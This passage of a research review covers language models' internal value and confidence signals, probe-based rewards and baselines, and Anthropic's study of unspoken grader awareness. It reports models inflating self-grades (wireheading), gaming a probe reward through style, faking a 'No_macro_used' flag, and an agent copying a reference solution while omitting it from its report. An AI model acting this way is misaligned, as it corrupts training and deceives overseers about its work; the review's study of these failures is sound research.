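These results show that training on preferences can shift the axis, although nothing in DPO refers to it. But the shift is modest, since the preferred word scored highest in just over a third of trials. The models picked that word in almost nine out of ten, so their choice must depend largely on something else.

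The preferred words also affected unrelated work. The researchers gave 20 of these models programming problems and asked them to use a certain word in function and variable names. Programs written with the preferred word had fewer lines, comments and type hints. Other words barely changed the programs, and in models trained to avoid a word, using it made the code longer. Jiang and colleagues conclude that writing a preferred word raises the internal value, which makes the model more confident about the code.

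That explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested its middle step. Another possibility is that the preferred answers in training were just the name of an item, so the models learned to associate that word with a short reply. To help decide between these explanations, researchers could remove the part of the hidden state that lies along the axis and check whether the comments return to the code.

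If the effect is real, it could matter for correctness as well as style. In one printed problem, the task is to find when the last of several ants will fall off a plank. The program written with the preferred word, "vase", mixes up the ants moving left with those moving right. For a plank of length 4 with ants moving left from positions 3 and 4 and right from 0 and 1, it returns 1. The program written with the control word "candle" returns the correct answer, 4. A single example can't show how often this happens.

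### A second axis for approval

An appendix describes a comparison relevant to expected approval. The researchers built a "boundary" axis from the same game by subtracting the hidden states of the discovery paragraph, written before the user had given any +1, from those of the paragraph after it. They tested both axes on ten of the preference-trained models, measuring the preferred word both in the user's list of options and in the model's answer.

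Training hardly changed how often the preferred word scored highest on the value axis in the user's list (19.3% before, 20.2% after), but it raised the rate in the answer from 24.1% to 35.9%. On the boundary axis, the rate rose in both places. Similarly, steering the hidden states of one option in the list up the boundary axis made the untrained model choose it more often (44.1%, compared with 37.7%), but steering them up the value axis did not.

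Jiang and colleagues interpret the boundary axis as how likely something is to earn the user's approval, and the value axis as the model's confidence in what it is doing. The results suggest that the two directions differ, but these interpretations are less certain because the boundary axis compares text written before and after the first +1. It could instead represent approval the user has already given, or a later stage of the conversation.

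### Real prompts and a model that recognises tests

The researchers also measured the score just before the model began to answer, at the end of each of 57,432 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. In the highest-scoring quarter, 33% of prompts asked the model to extract information from text the user supplied, compared with none in the lowest quarter. Open-ended prompts made up 54% of the highest quarter and 72% of the lowest, and politically sensitive prompts were also least common in the highest quarter. The prompts with the lowest scores include "is Taiwan China?" and "is palestine a country?", along with harmless requests, such as one for a synopsis of *Swan Lake*.

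Jiang and colleagues interpret this as low confidence about sensitive questions. Low expected approval would fit equally well, since any answer about Taiwan will displease somebody and training may have made such answers risky. Length could also explain the pattern. The printed examples with high scores contain long passages, while those with low scores are about a line each, and a direction that partly tracks position in the text would rank them the same way. The pattern was absent in the base model, the version of Qwen before post-training (the stages that turn it into an assistant). This makes length alone a less likely explanation, though a direction found in one model may not mean the same thing in another.

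Fine-tuning on a set of questions and answers had a similar effect to preference training. After the researchers trained Qwen on GSM8K's school maths problems or on a set of science questions, the score rose on held-out answers from the same set but not on MATH-500's competition problems. The model may have become more confident in that subject, or the answers may just be closer to the text it now writes.

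The last case concerns a larger model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B. Another group had fine-tuned it on invented documents describing a company called Wood Labs that evaluates AI models, and had trained it to write type hints when it classifies its situation as an evaluation and to omit them in real use. Jiang and colleagues built a new value axis for the original Nemotron, with an AUROC of about 0.8 on held-out criteria. They used it to score the original and fine-tuned models on 50 programming questions. They told the model in one prompt that it had a connection to Wood Labs and in the other that it had been deployed to a chat site. Neither prompt mentioned a test.

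The two kinds of prompt scored about the same in the original model. In the fine-tuned model, the Wood Labs prompts scored higher, with a Cohen's d of about 0.7 at the layer the researchers used. If the scores follow a bell curve, this corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.69.

Jiang and colleagues offer two explanations for the higher value. The model may link evaluation with expected reward, or tests may have clearer criteria for success, such as using type hints. The first would make the value a sign of expected approval, and the second a sign of expected correctness. Familiarity is a third possibility, because the fine-tuning documents were all about Wood Labs, and scores also rose on familiar material after the training on GSM8K. The higher value can't be causing the type hints here if the axis works as it does in Qwen, where pushing the value up made them rarer.

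### The functional welfare axis

The guessing game did not change Qwen's weights. In *How's it going?*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) used actual reinforcement learning and found a direction with similar effects. They trained several language models to move through a maze made of emoji. Reaching a triangular ruler earned a reward, reaching a card index brought a punishment, and receipts were neutral. They chose these emoji because none of them has strong emotional associations, and they repeated the experiment with the reward and the punishment swapped.

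The researchers extracted one direction from moves that led to the reward and another from moves that led to the punishment. Each direction is the average hidden state for one kind of move minus the average for all other moves, including neutral ones. The two directions were nearly opposite. This would have been true by definition if the researchers had compared only rewarded and punished moves, since a − b is the exact opposite of b − a. In comments on a summary of *How's it going?* on the forum LessWrong, Han said the directions were also nearly opposite when the researchers compared each kind of move with neutral moves alone.

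The punishment direction makes words about failure and impossibility more likely, and it aligns with directions for negative emotions. Steering along it made the models describe themselves more negatively, backtrack excessively, refuse more requests and express more uncertainty. Steering along the reward direction did the opposite. The researchers call the two directions together a functional welfare axis, an estimate of how well or badly things are going for the model relative to its goals, but they do not claim that the model experiences anything.

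Their evidence goes further than the work on Qwen3-8B in one respect, because the axis also tracked whether answers were correct, both on maths problems and on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. It did so even among answers given with similar confidence, so the axis contains some information about success beyond confidence.

The reward did not create the axis. When Han and colleagues applied the directions from the trained models to the same models from before the maze training, steering had the same effects. They also found the effects in models that had only learned to predict text. The results largely held up when they taught the maze through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples and never receives a reward. It is more likely that models learn from human writing what it looks like when things go well or badly, and that later training attaches new goals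 to that distinction. This agrees with Xu and colleagues' finding that many of their value neurons were the same before and after reinforcement learning.

When a reader asked whether the axis follows the total reward over a whole path through the maze, and not just the kind of tile at its end, Han said he didn't know. *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs*, a later post on the same forum, points out that the axis combines tracking success with reacting to failure. It also notes that steering towards reward makes a model more confident whether or not it is right.

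Nobody has reported how closely this direction matches the value axis in the same model. Jiang and colleagues describe the two as related because steering along them has similar effects.

### Success, confidence or approval

In the guessing game, success and approval are the same thing. A paragraph with a dash in it is right only because the user will give it +1. The way the direction was built therefore can't show whether it tracks success or approval, and none of the later tests included a case where the grader would reject a correct answer or approve a wrong one.

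The least well supported reading is that the score measures expected success in the strict sense. Jiang and colleagues did not compare the score with success rates from rollouts, so we don't know whether it tracks the true chance of success after a mistake. The renamed variables also suggest that the score can fall when the chance of success hasn't changed.

Confidence fits more of the results, including the stated judgements, the backtracking, the amount of explanation and the effects of steering on each. This confidence may be closer to a general impression that the text is going well and can continue as it is. Clear code, familiar material and a favourite word could all strengthen that impression without making the answer better.

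That doesn't rule out approval, because models may not represent the two separately. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct support or oppose 175 statements about values, such as whether abortion should be legal. They took the direction along which its hidden states varied most. Scores along it correlated at 0.995 with scores along a direction for true and false claims about the order of letters. Correlations this high are easier to get when the statements fall into two groups, and the direction might represent little more than the model being about to say yes. Even so, steering along it changed the model's reasoning as well as its verdict. When steered towards the false claim that "ice" comes before "house" in alphabetical order, the model justified it by writing that "i" comes before "h".

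If Qwen3-8B also represents good and true along nearly the same direction, an axis built from approval would track confidence in every test that Jiang and colleagues ran. A variant of their game could separate expected approval from confidence by having the player solve sums for a user who gives +1 only to answers that are one too large. Once the pattern was clear, the researchers could insert a correct answer, which this user would reject, and a wrong answer the user would accept. If the wrong answer scored higher on the axis, that would suggest the axis tracks expected approval, provided the prompt still asked for the true sum.

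## Using a model's self-assessment to train it

Unlike steering, which changes a model's behaviour for one answer, training changes its weights. Developers can use a model's self-assessment as the reward in training, or subtract it from the reward as a baseline, a reference point for how well the model usually does.

### Why a baseline leaves the goal unchanged

Reinforcement learning moves the weights along the policy gradient, the direction that raises the expected reward fastest. For a question x, an answer y and a reward R, it is

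∇J = E[ R(x, y) ∇ log π(y|x) ]

where ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction that makes the answer y more probable. The training program estimates this average from a limited sample of answers, so the estimate is noisy. Subtracting a baseline b(x) from the reward introduces an extra term, whose average is

E[ b(x) ∇ log π(y|x) ] = b(x) Σ π(y|x) ∇ log π(y|x)

= b(x) ∇ Σ π(y|x) = b(x) ∇1 = 0

The sums run over all possible answers, whose probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are. Subtracting a baseline therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged, but a good baseline makes the estimate less noisy. Suppose a model solves a question 40% of the time and a single weight sets the log-odds of success. Then ∇ log π is 0.6 for a right answer and −0.4 for a wrong one, and each sampled answer contributes the following update.

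| | Right answer (40%) | Wrong answer (60%) | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No baseline | 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.086 |
| Baseline of 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.010 |

The proof fails if the baseline depends on the answer. Training then follows the gradient of E[R − b(x, y)], which rewards answers that lower the baseline. If b came from a perfect correctness probe applied to the same answer, R − b would always be zero and the model would learn nothing.

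### POISE

Common training methods differ mainly in where they get the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) uses the group's average reward. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second network, the critic, to predict value. The critic is usually as large as the model, which roughly doubles the resources needed for training.

GRPO's groups have a less obvious cost. If a training step uses B answers in total, with m answers to each question, the variance of the gradient estimate is

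(1/B) Σ_w + (m/B) Σ_b

where Σ_w is the variance between answers to one question and Σ_b is the variance between questions. For a fixed B and an equally good baseline, more answers per question means fewer questions and a noisier estimate.

Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, derive this formula and propose POISE, a method that predicts the baseline from hidden states the model has already computed. For Qwen3-4B, their probe takes the average layer-19 hidden state over the last ten tokens of the prompt and over the last ten tokens of the reasoning. It also takes the average entropy of the whole output, of the reasoning and of the final answer. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. A linear regression turns these inputs, 5,123 numbers in all, into a predicted reward.

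Because the probe reads the generated reasoning, using its output directly would bias the gradient. Choi and colleagues avoid this by sampling two independent answers to each question and swapping their predictions:

A₁ = R(y₁) − g(φ₂)

A₂ = R(y₂) − g(φ₁)

Here φ₁ and φ₂ are the probe's inputs from the two answers, g is the probe, and A₁ and A₂ are the credits the answers receive. If the model wrote in a way that lowered the probe's prediction for one answer, the other answer would receive more credit whether it was good or bad, and the model would gain nothing on average.

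The probe's training label is also the reward of the other answer, so the probe learns how often the model solves the question, not whether the answer it is given is right. A probe that detects only difficulty is a problem for most of the experiments described so far, but it is what a baseline over whole answers needs. POISE's success therefore isn't evidence that a model tracks how its current attempt is going.

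On new maths questions, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.834 with the model's success rate over eight answers. The correlation was 0.821 using only the reasoning states, 0.569 using only the prompt states and 0.494 using the length of the answer. Entropy alone reached 0.780, so much of the signal is also present in the model's output probabilities.

Choi and colleagues also compared the probe with a critic as large as the model, using four models and five datasets. The probe had the higher correlation in 18 of the 20 combinations. For Qwen3-4B on one maths dataset, the probe's correlation was 0.870 and the critic's was 0.676. But the critic read only the question, while the probe also read an answer. The 0.569 for prompt states suggests that the probe would have had the lower correlation if it too had read only the question.

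The main training runs covered maths, code, science, logic, simulation and tables, and a program checked every answer. In the table below, RLOO is the closest comparison because it also samples two answers, but it uses the other answer's actual reward as the baseline. DAPO is a refined version of GRPO. Scores are averages over 17 benchmarks.

| Training method | Source of the baseline | Answers per question | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
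|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 50.2 | 34.8 |
| RLOO | Reward of the other answer | 2 | 56.4 | 48.3 |
| DAPO | Average of the group | 8 | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| PPO | Critic | 1 | 57.2 | 49.3 |
| POISE | Probe | 2 | 58.1 | 49.9 |

POISE beats PPO by less than a point on both models, and another training run might reverse that. A stronger argument for POISE is that it saves computation, since a linear probe needs almost none. In a first version, from May 2026, Choi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on maths in 36 hours, compared with 49 for DAPO, and reached about the same accuracy (50.0% and 50.8%). A smaller model took 18 hours instead of 24.

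In a test on maths alone, full POISE raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 25.8% to 50.1%. Without the swap, each answer's baseline came from its own hidden states, and accuracy reached only 40.7%. A probe restricted to the prompt needs no swap, and training with one raised accuracy to 47.5%.

Choi and colleagues leave open whether a probe could predict rewards from a less exact grader, such as another language model. If it could, the baseline would estimate the grader's expected approval.

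### A baseline that changes within the answer

POISE gives every token in an answer the same credit. A finer baseline can vary from token to token without biasing the gradient, as long as its value at each token depends only on the text before it. PPO's critic is meant to provide such a baseline, but *Hista and Numca* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found that it was barely more accurate than the group average. They estimated the value of each partial maths solution from 20 fresh rollouts. Measured against these estimates on new problems, the critic's average error was 0.161 and the group average's was 0.164.

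Their alternative, Hista, uses hidden states to find similar partial answers to the same question. It then averages the final rewards of the closest matches, giving more weight to the closer ones. On general maths problems with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, its average error was 0.145, compared with 0.208 for the group average, 0.187 for a critic that had already trained on the same data, and 0.160 for two fresh rollouts from each point.

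Question difficulty can't explain Hista's advantage over the group average, because both use only answers to the same question. Both the hidden states and the text carry information about progress here. On problems with many numbers, matching partial answers by the numbers they contained worked slightly better than matching hidden states (0.132 versus 0.142, where lower is better). Adding Hista to DAPO had a modest benefit for training, changing the average maths score of each of nine base models by between −0.4 and +2.3 points.

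### Choosing between answers

A probe can also improve results without training the model, by selecting among the answers the model writes. In *Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies*, Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues (2025) built such a probe, LiLaVe, for Llama 3.1 8B. It scores hidden states from five layers at each of the last 16 tokens and averages the scores. The researchers trained the probe, a set of small decision trees, on 1,000 questions from each dataset.

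The table compares its AUROC on finished answers with that of three other methods. The separate verifier is a copy of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on more than 250,000 examples. The researchers tested two such verifiers, and the table shows the better one.

| Predictor | GSM8K | Linear equations | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiLaVe | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Confidence the model states | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
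| Token probabilities | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Separate verifier | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

LiLaVe nearly matched the verifier with a small fraction of the computation. It also helped decide when Llama should revise an answer. Telling Llama to correct every answer lowered accuracy by 15 to 30 percentage points, because it changed many right answers to wrong ones. Telling it to correct only answers with low LiLaVe scores gave clear gains on two datasets and small gains on the other two.

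When there were many candidates, choosing the highest-scoring answer did worse than taking the most common final answer. Piotrowski and colleagues suggest that a larger sample is more likely to contain a wrong answer that the probe scores highly. Selection therefore exploits the probe's errors to some extent, even though the model itself doesn't change. Weighting votes by the scores gave the best accuracy on all four datasets in that test.

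LiLaVe did better than chance even on the first tokens of an answer, though this may partly reflect how hard the question is. *Internal Value Functions* describes a predictor made for partial answers that uses hidden states to estimate how likely the reasoning is to reach the right answer. It matched or outperformed process reward models, separate networks that score each step, and needed much less computation. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Multi-Step Reasoning by Probing Internal States* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) likewise uses a small probe to check intermediate steps and choose which to continue from.

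### When the model's own grade is the reward

In all these uses, either there is no training or something other than the probe determines what counts as success in training. Africa and Ting removed that outside check in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2026). Wireheading means raising the reward by controlling how it is measured instead of doing the task.

The model writes an answer and then a grade g between 0 and 1, and the training program uses g as the reward. Suppose that the model's honest grades average at most r, which is below 1 because its work is imperfect. Writing "1" every time earns more, however bad the answers are. The same holds over many rounds when later rewards count for less by a factor γ each round:

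always the top grade: 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

one honest round, then the top grade: at most r + γ/(1 − γ)

difference: at least 1 − r, which is positive

Once the model always writes the top grade, the reward no longer depends on the answer, so training no longer favors good answers.

Africa and Ting trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B for 500 rounds on three tasks: judging whether film reviews were positive, single-digit arithmetic, and one-sentence summaries of news articles. A program scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures their overlap with a reference text. In a control condition, the true score was the reward and the model wrote no grade. In the "honest" condition, the model wrote a grade but the reward was still the true score.

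When the grade was the reward, Llama's reward on summaries rose to about 0.95, while its true score was about 0.05. The true score in the control condition was about 0.20. Inflation, which Africa and Ting measure as the average grade minus the average true score, was about 0.92 on summaries and 0.20 on film reviews. Mistral also inflated its grades on arithmetic but still got about 75% of the sums right, so a model can learn to inflate its grade and still do the task.

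When the program recorded the grade without rewarding it, inflation was near zero or negative on arithmetic and film reviews but still about 0.55 on summaries. The researchers attribute the inflation on summaries to overconfidence. The scale may also contribute, because a good one-sentence summary can share few words with the reference. A model that sensibly gave its summary 0.7 would seem to inflate its grade if the ROUGE score was 0.2. The difference between 0.92 and 0.55 is better evidence of the reward's effect, though it reflects both higher grades and worse summaries.

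Giving itself the top grade was also a very easy exploit, since the model only had to write a number. Africa and Ting warn that a more capable model might inflate grades that don't affect its reward, for example to influence whether people deploy it, but their experiment did not test this.

### Confidence and agreement as rewards

Some methods compute a reward from a model's own outputs without having it write a grade. They reward the model for assigning high probability to its own words, or for giving the most common answer among several attempts. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) show in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that these rewards all strengthen preferences the model already has.

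Suppose a model answers one question correctly 60% of the time. On another, it gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. Rewarding the model for giving its most common answer pushes its success rate towards 100% on the first question and 0% on the second. This helps overall if its most common answer is right on most questions.

He and colleagues found that performance rose at first and later collapsed with every method they tried. How soon it collapsed depended mainly on how well the model's initial confidence matched its correctness, and adjusting the training settings did not prevent it. Training on small datasets avoided the collapse. Rewards from a separate self-verification task also kept improving the model without the collapse. That task makes use of the fact that checking an answer can be easier than finding one.

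### One probe as selector and as reward

A student project at Stanford, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* by Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), used the same kind of probe for several purposes. The task was Countdown, in which the model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target. Most of the work used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, and Countdown has a rigid format, so the results may not hold for larger models or more varied tasks.

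After ordinary reinforcement learning, a linear probe at the end of the reasoning predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.98. Using the probe to choose the best of 16 answers raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. In a version with 1.5 billion parameters, the gain was 8.6 percentage points.

The students then trained the small model with the probe's output as the only reward. They started one run from the version that had already been through reinforcement learning and the other from the version that had not. The probe's average score rose to 0.99 in both runs, but the accuracy of the model's first answer on new problems fell from 55.0% to 23.6% in one run and from 29.0% to 7.3% in the other.

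The second run shows how the score could rise while accuracy fell. In the data used to train the probe, correct answers tended to share a style of reasoning marked by phrases such as "let me" and "step by step". The share of outputs with at least three such markers rose from 15% in the ordinary model to 100% in this run, while the correlation between the markers and correctness fell from 0.32 to 0.03. In one case, the model wrote orderly steps and then gave (62 − 58) × (89 − 68) as a way to reach 25, though it equals 84.

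Yeung and Ramaswamy also argue that reward training made the probe's direction influence the model's accuracy. Before this training, steering along the direction had no clear effect. Afterwards, accuracy was 8 points higher than when steering in a random direction, but only at one of three steering strengths and with roughly 100 test cases, so the difference could easily be chance.

They wrote code to use the probe as a baseline but didn't run the experiment. Their design, like POISE's, takes each answer's baseline from other answers to the same question, so POISE tests what they left untested, though with a different probe. They did test two compromises. In the first, they multiplied the probe's score by the checker's, so a wrong answer scored at most 0.1. In the second, the probe chose four of every eight answers for the model to learn from, while the checker still supplied the reward.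 Accuracy was 61.1% with the first method and 59.8% with the second, compared with 58.3% for ordinary training. The gains weren't statistically significant, but neither method caused a collapse.

The probe worked well as a selector but failed as a reward because training then reinforced any change that raised its score, whether or not the answers improved. Before that, style was a usable sign of correctness because nothing rewarded the model for breaking the link between them. With POISE's swap, training does not, on average, reward the model for changing the prediction. Without the swap, training rewards the model for lowering the probe's prediction, and accuracy suffers even though the true reward is still part of the update.

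### Rewarding an accurate self-assessment

A model can gain by changing its self-assessment without harm if only accurate assessments pay off. This requires knowing the right answer during training. *SanSi* (2026) describes such a reward for a model that chooses among options. If the model samples option k, its reward is d_k − p_k, where d_k is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, and p_k is the probability the model gave that option. A confident wrong choice is therefore costly. Treating the reward as a fixed number during each update, the expected gradient is

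Σ p_k (d_k − p_k) ∇ log p_k = Σ (d_k − p_k) ∇p_k = −∇ ½ Σ (p_k − d_k)²

The last sum is the Brier score, so this training pushes the probabilities towards the true frequencies instead of simply raising them. In three runs, the expected calibration error was 0.093, 0.071 and 0.064. Ordinary supervised training gave 0.099, 0.100 and 0.079, with similar accuracy.

The same idea can help agents that evaluate their own actions. *Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation* (2026) combines these self-evaluations with the task reward. Without a correction, the self-evaluations can lead an agent to take actions that it rates highly but that hurt its performance. The method counteracts this by adding a reward for evaluations that match the real completion rate.

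In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) had more success using probe scores as a reward. They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT to retract or correct false claims in its answers. Probes scored each attempt from the hidden states of the original model as it processed the text, not those of the model in training, so the model in training could change its score only through what it wrote. A separate reward for clear, relevant writing limited some easy exploits.

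The finished system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model alone. It included probes that flagged doubtful claims and chose the best of 32 corrections. The original model produced about 31% fewer when it had the same flagging and its corrections were inserted into the text. Only 10 of the 58 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims before any corrections.

Having the probe read a frozen model may have helped, but it wouldn't have stopped the exploit in Countdown, where the model raised its score by writing in a certain style, because such a probe can still reward the wrong kind of text. Prasad and colleagues had trained their probes to imitate the judgements of Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, on the same kind of corrections that the probes would later reward. That may have left the model fewer ways to raise its score through style, but they didn't test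 how long the probes would remain reliable under further training.

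## Unspoken reasoning about graders in Claude Mythos 5

The small model in the Countdown experiment learned to write in a style that its probe scored highly, but it could have done so without representing the probe. Anthropic has looked for signs that a much larger model internally represents its grader while it works. It published the results in June 2026 in the system card (a document on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

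The search covered coding tasks used in training. In some of them, the reward depended on another language model's judgement of the assistant's behavior and how it presented its work. A high score from such a grader doesn't guarantee that the work is correct, unlike a high score from the exact checkers used in most of the earlier experiments.

### Turning a hidden state into text

Most of the evidence comes from natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An NLA consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a single hidden state h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description z of fewer than 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, reads only that description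 and tries to rebuild the hidden state. Training minimises the average squared error:

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the rebuilt state. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, and its reward is higher the closer the reconstructor gets to h.

The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

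where h̄ is the average hidden state. Always guessing the average gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never met a hidden state in place of a word. The researchers therefore began by training both models on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of the text leading up to each hidden state. This brought the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

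This procedure doesn't check whether a description is true. The verbalizer is rewarded for any text that helps to rebuild the state, and it often invents details. Given a passage about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check such claims against the original text. A substantial share were false, and this share stayed about the same throughout training. Claims about the general theme were accurate more often than names and quotations. Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true.

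Those checks were possible because the researchers had the passage. They have no such record of what a model privately represents, so they can't check a description of its reasoning about a grader in the same way. Anthropic cautions that an NLA description alone indicates only that the model associates its situation with an idea. The model may not be reasoning about the idea or acting on it.

### Early cases in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6

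An NLA had already revealed signs of grader awareness in an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. In one training episode, the model was told not to use macros (short commands that stand for longer pieces of code). It used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to "True". Its written output gave no reason for this. The NLA's descriptions presented the variable as a way to mislead a presumed grader.

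A single case like this can't show that the model's representation of a grader influenced it, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an experiment on Claude Opus 4.6. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd number.

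The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description of the hidden state at the end of the formula. They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's hidden state at that one token. Odd answers became much more common, and the increase was larger than after adding a random vector. Every answer was still a number. Since the edit only changed what happens to even numbers, it can't have worked just by making the word "odd" more prominent.

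This is good evidence that the model used information about what would be rewarded. But the formula was in the prompt, so the model only had to read it. The researchers also describe the model's behaviour on this prompt as brittle. In ordinary training, the prompt often doesn't mention a grader, and the model has to infer that there is one.

### A model trained to please a flawed grader

Researchers can test an NLA on a model whose relationship to its grader is known. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to do what it believes reward models will score highly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of that model based on Claude Haiku 3.5.

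That model first trained on invented documents about a fictitious Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as rating recipes higher if they include chocolate and rating answers lower if they advise seeing a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide why it did so.

An auditing agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to find the root cause of the model's odd behaviour. Agents with an NLA could succeed without seeing any of the training data. In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and found NLA descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models. Sparse autoencoders, an older tool that breaks a hidden state down into a few features from a long learned list, did not reliably help. They showed features for individual biases, but not the idea that connected them.

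The test shows that an NLA can reveal a link to a grader that the model conceals, but not that the link was present in each hidden state. The verbalizer started as a copy of the same model, so it had also learned about the invented study and might have drawn on that when it detected a chocolate recipe. A verbalizer copied from Mythos 5 could likewise mention a grader because it has learned that coding exercises usually have one.

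The results also depended on which layer the NLA was trained on. Explanations from an NLA trained just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models, while those from one trained two-thirds of the way through named some of the biases but not reward models. A low measured rate of grader awareness could therefore mean that the researchers read the wrong layer.

### Counting aware episodes in Mythos 5

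Anthropic ran its main analysis on a version of Claude Mythos 5 other than the final one, and it warns that the differences could significantly change the results. It also sorted the coding environments (training tasks together with their tools and graders) by how likely they were to encourage "grader hacking", which means exploiting a language-model grader to get a higher reward.

The researchers picked 50 random tokens that the model had written in each episode, or complete attempt at a task. They used the NLA to describe the hidden state at each token, and a judge marked any description that showed awareness of a grader. In a second pass, a Claude model received those descriptions, the nearby text, and a summary of the environment and the episode. It decided whether the episode showed unspoken grader awareness and, if so, whether that awareness was nominal or exploitative. Awareness counted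 as exploitative if the model in the episode also considered how the grader would see its actions.

Anthropic presents the rates in charts. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), an agency's guide to the system card for software engineers, gives these approximate values:

| Source of the episodes | Any unspoken grader awareness | Exploitative awareness |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk coding environments | 24% | 6% |
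| Low-risk coding environments | 3% | 0.5% |
| Coding work inside Anthropic | 3% | |

In the high-risk environments, about three-quarters of the aware episodes were nominal. Almost all of the awareness went unspoken, so a person reading the transcripts would have missed it.

In an exploitative case described elsewhere in the system card, a coding agent was working in a folder whose version history contained the finished reference solution. Nothing in the task forbade looking at it. The model noted in its visible reasoning that the task was graded. It used the solution and justified a choice copied from it as ordinary engineering. At that point, the NLA output described reasoning that had to look like "good engineering practice" and not just like "matching the grader". In its final report to the user, the model mentioned neither the solution nor the version history.

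The 24% doesn't mean that the model spent a quarter of its time thinking about graders. Suppose that a fraction p of tokens would produce a grader-aware description. The chance of finding at least one such token in a sample of 50 is

1 − (1 − p)^50

This reaches 24% when p is 0.55%, or about one token in 180, and 3% when p is about one in 1,600. The calculation treats the tokens as independent and assumes that the second judge accepts every case. Even a very low rate of invented graders could therefore produce the 3% figures. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a similar method to look for evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6, and it flagged 2 of 50 real coding sessions. Both were conversations about designing evaluations.

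Sampling can also miss evaluation awareness. In a test where Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer, the NLA detected evaluation awareness less often than the model openly expressed it. The relevant passage was a small part of a response thousands of tokens long, so a sample of 50 random tokens often missed it.

A constant rate of invention can't explain why the high-risk environments scored eight times as high as the low-risk ones. But the judge might explain part of the gap, because it saw a summary of the environment and may have been more likely to find exploitation where the summary made it seem likely. Having the judge assess the same descriptions without the summary would test this.

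### Checking the NLA against probes

Because NLAs can invent content, Anthropic compared the results with linear probes. The researchers recorded the hidden state at the end of a short prompt that said only that the assistant was writing code. They then did the same for longer versions, which added that this was a training episode, that the code would be graded on correctness or style, that a language model would judge it, or that the assistant was exploiting that judge. The difference between the short prompt's hidden state and each longer prompt's hidden state gave a direction.

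They then took the 50 hidden states from each episode, subtracted the average of all the states they had collected, and measured the cosine similarity with each direction. Similarity was higher in the high-risk environments than in the low-risk ones. Within the high-risk environments, it was also higher in the episodes that the NLA method had classified as aware.

The probes don't depend on the verbalizer, so their agreement with it makes it unlikely that the verbalizer's output is pure invention. But both methods might be responding to something simpler, such as a prompt that reads like an exercise with detailed rules about style. A model could strongly represent "this is an exercise" in some tasks without representing who will mark it. Evaluation awareness is a related concept, and the company's measures of it in Mythos 5 agree only weakly with one another.

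Anthropic also tried to measure grader awareness with sparse autoencoders but could not. It suggests that the relevant features may be missing, or that its way of interpreting features is inadequate, since grader awareness combines several simpler ideas.

### The rise over training

Grader awareness increased during training, mainly in the high-risk environments. Anthropic tested successive snapshots of the model, using the NLA to measure nominal and exploitative awareness separately. It also used a monitor that searched the model's visible reasoning for references to guidelines or instructions that did not exist in the task. All three measures rose, nominal awareness more than exploitative. The monitor flagged far fewer episodes than the NLA did.

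The monitor's result is useful because it doesn't rely on hidden states. An NLA trained on a late snapshot might describe earlier snapshots less accurately, which alone could make awareness seem to rise.

The increase isn't surprising if these tasks have hidden criteria, since a model trained on thousands of them could learn that presentation affects its score. Anthropic concludes that its training encourages grader awareness. It matters more whether that awareness changes what the model does.

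### Steering against grader awareness

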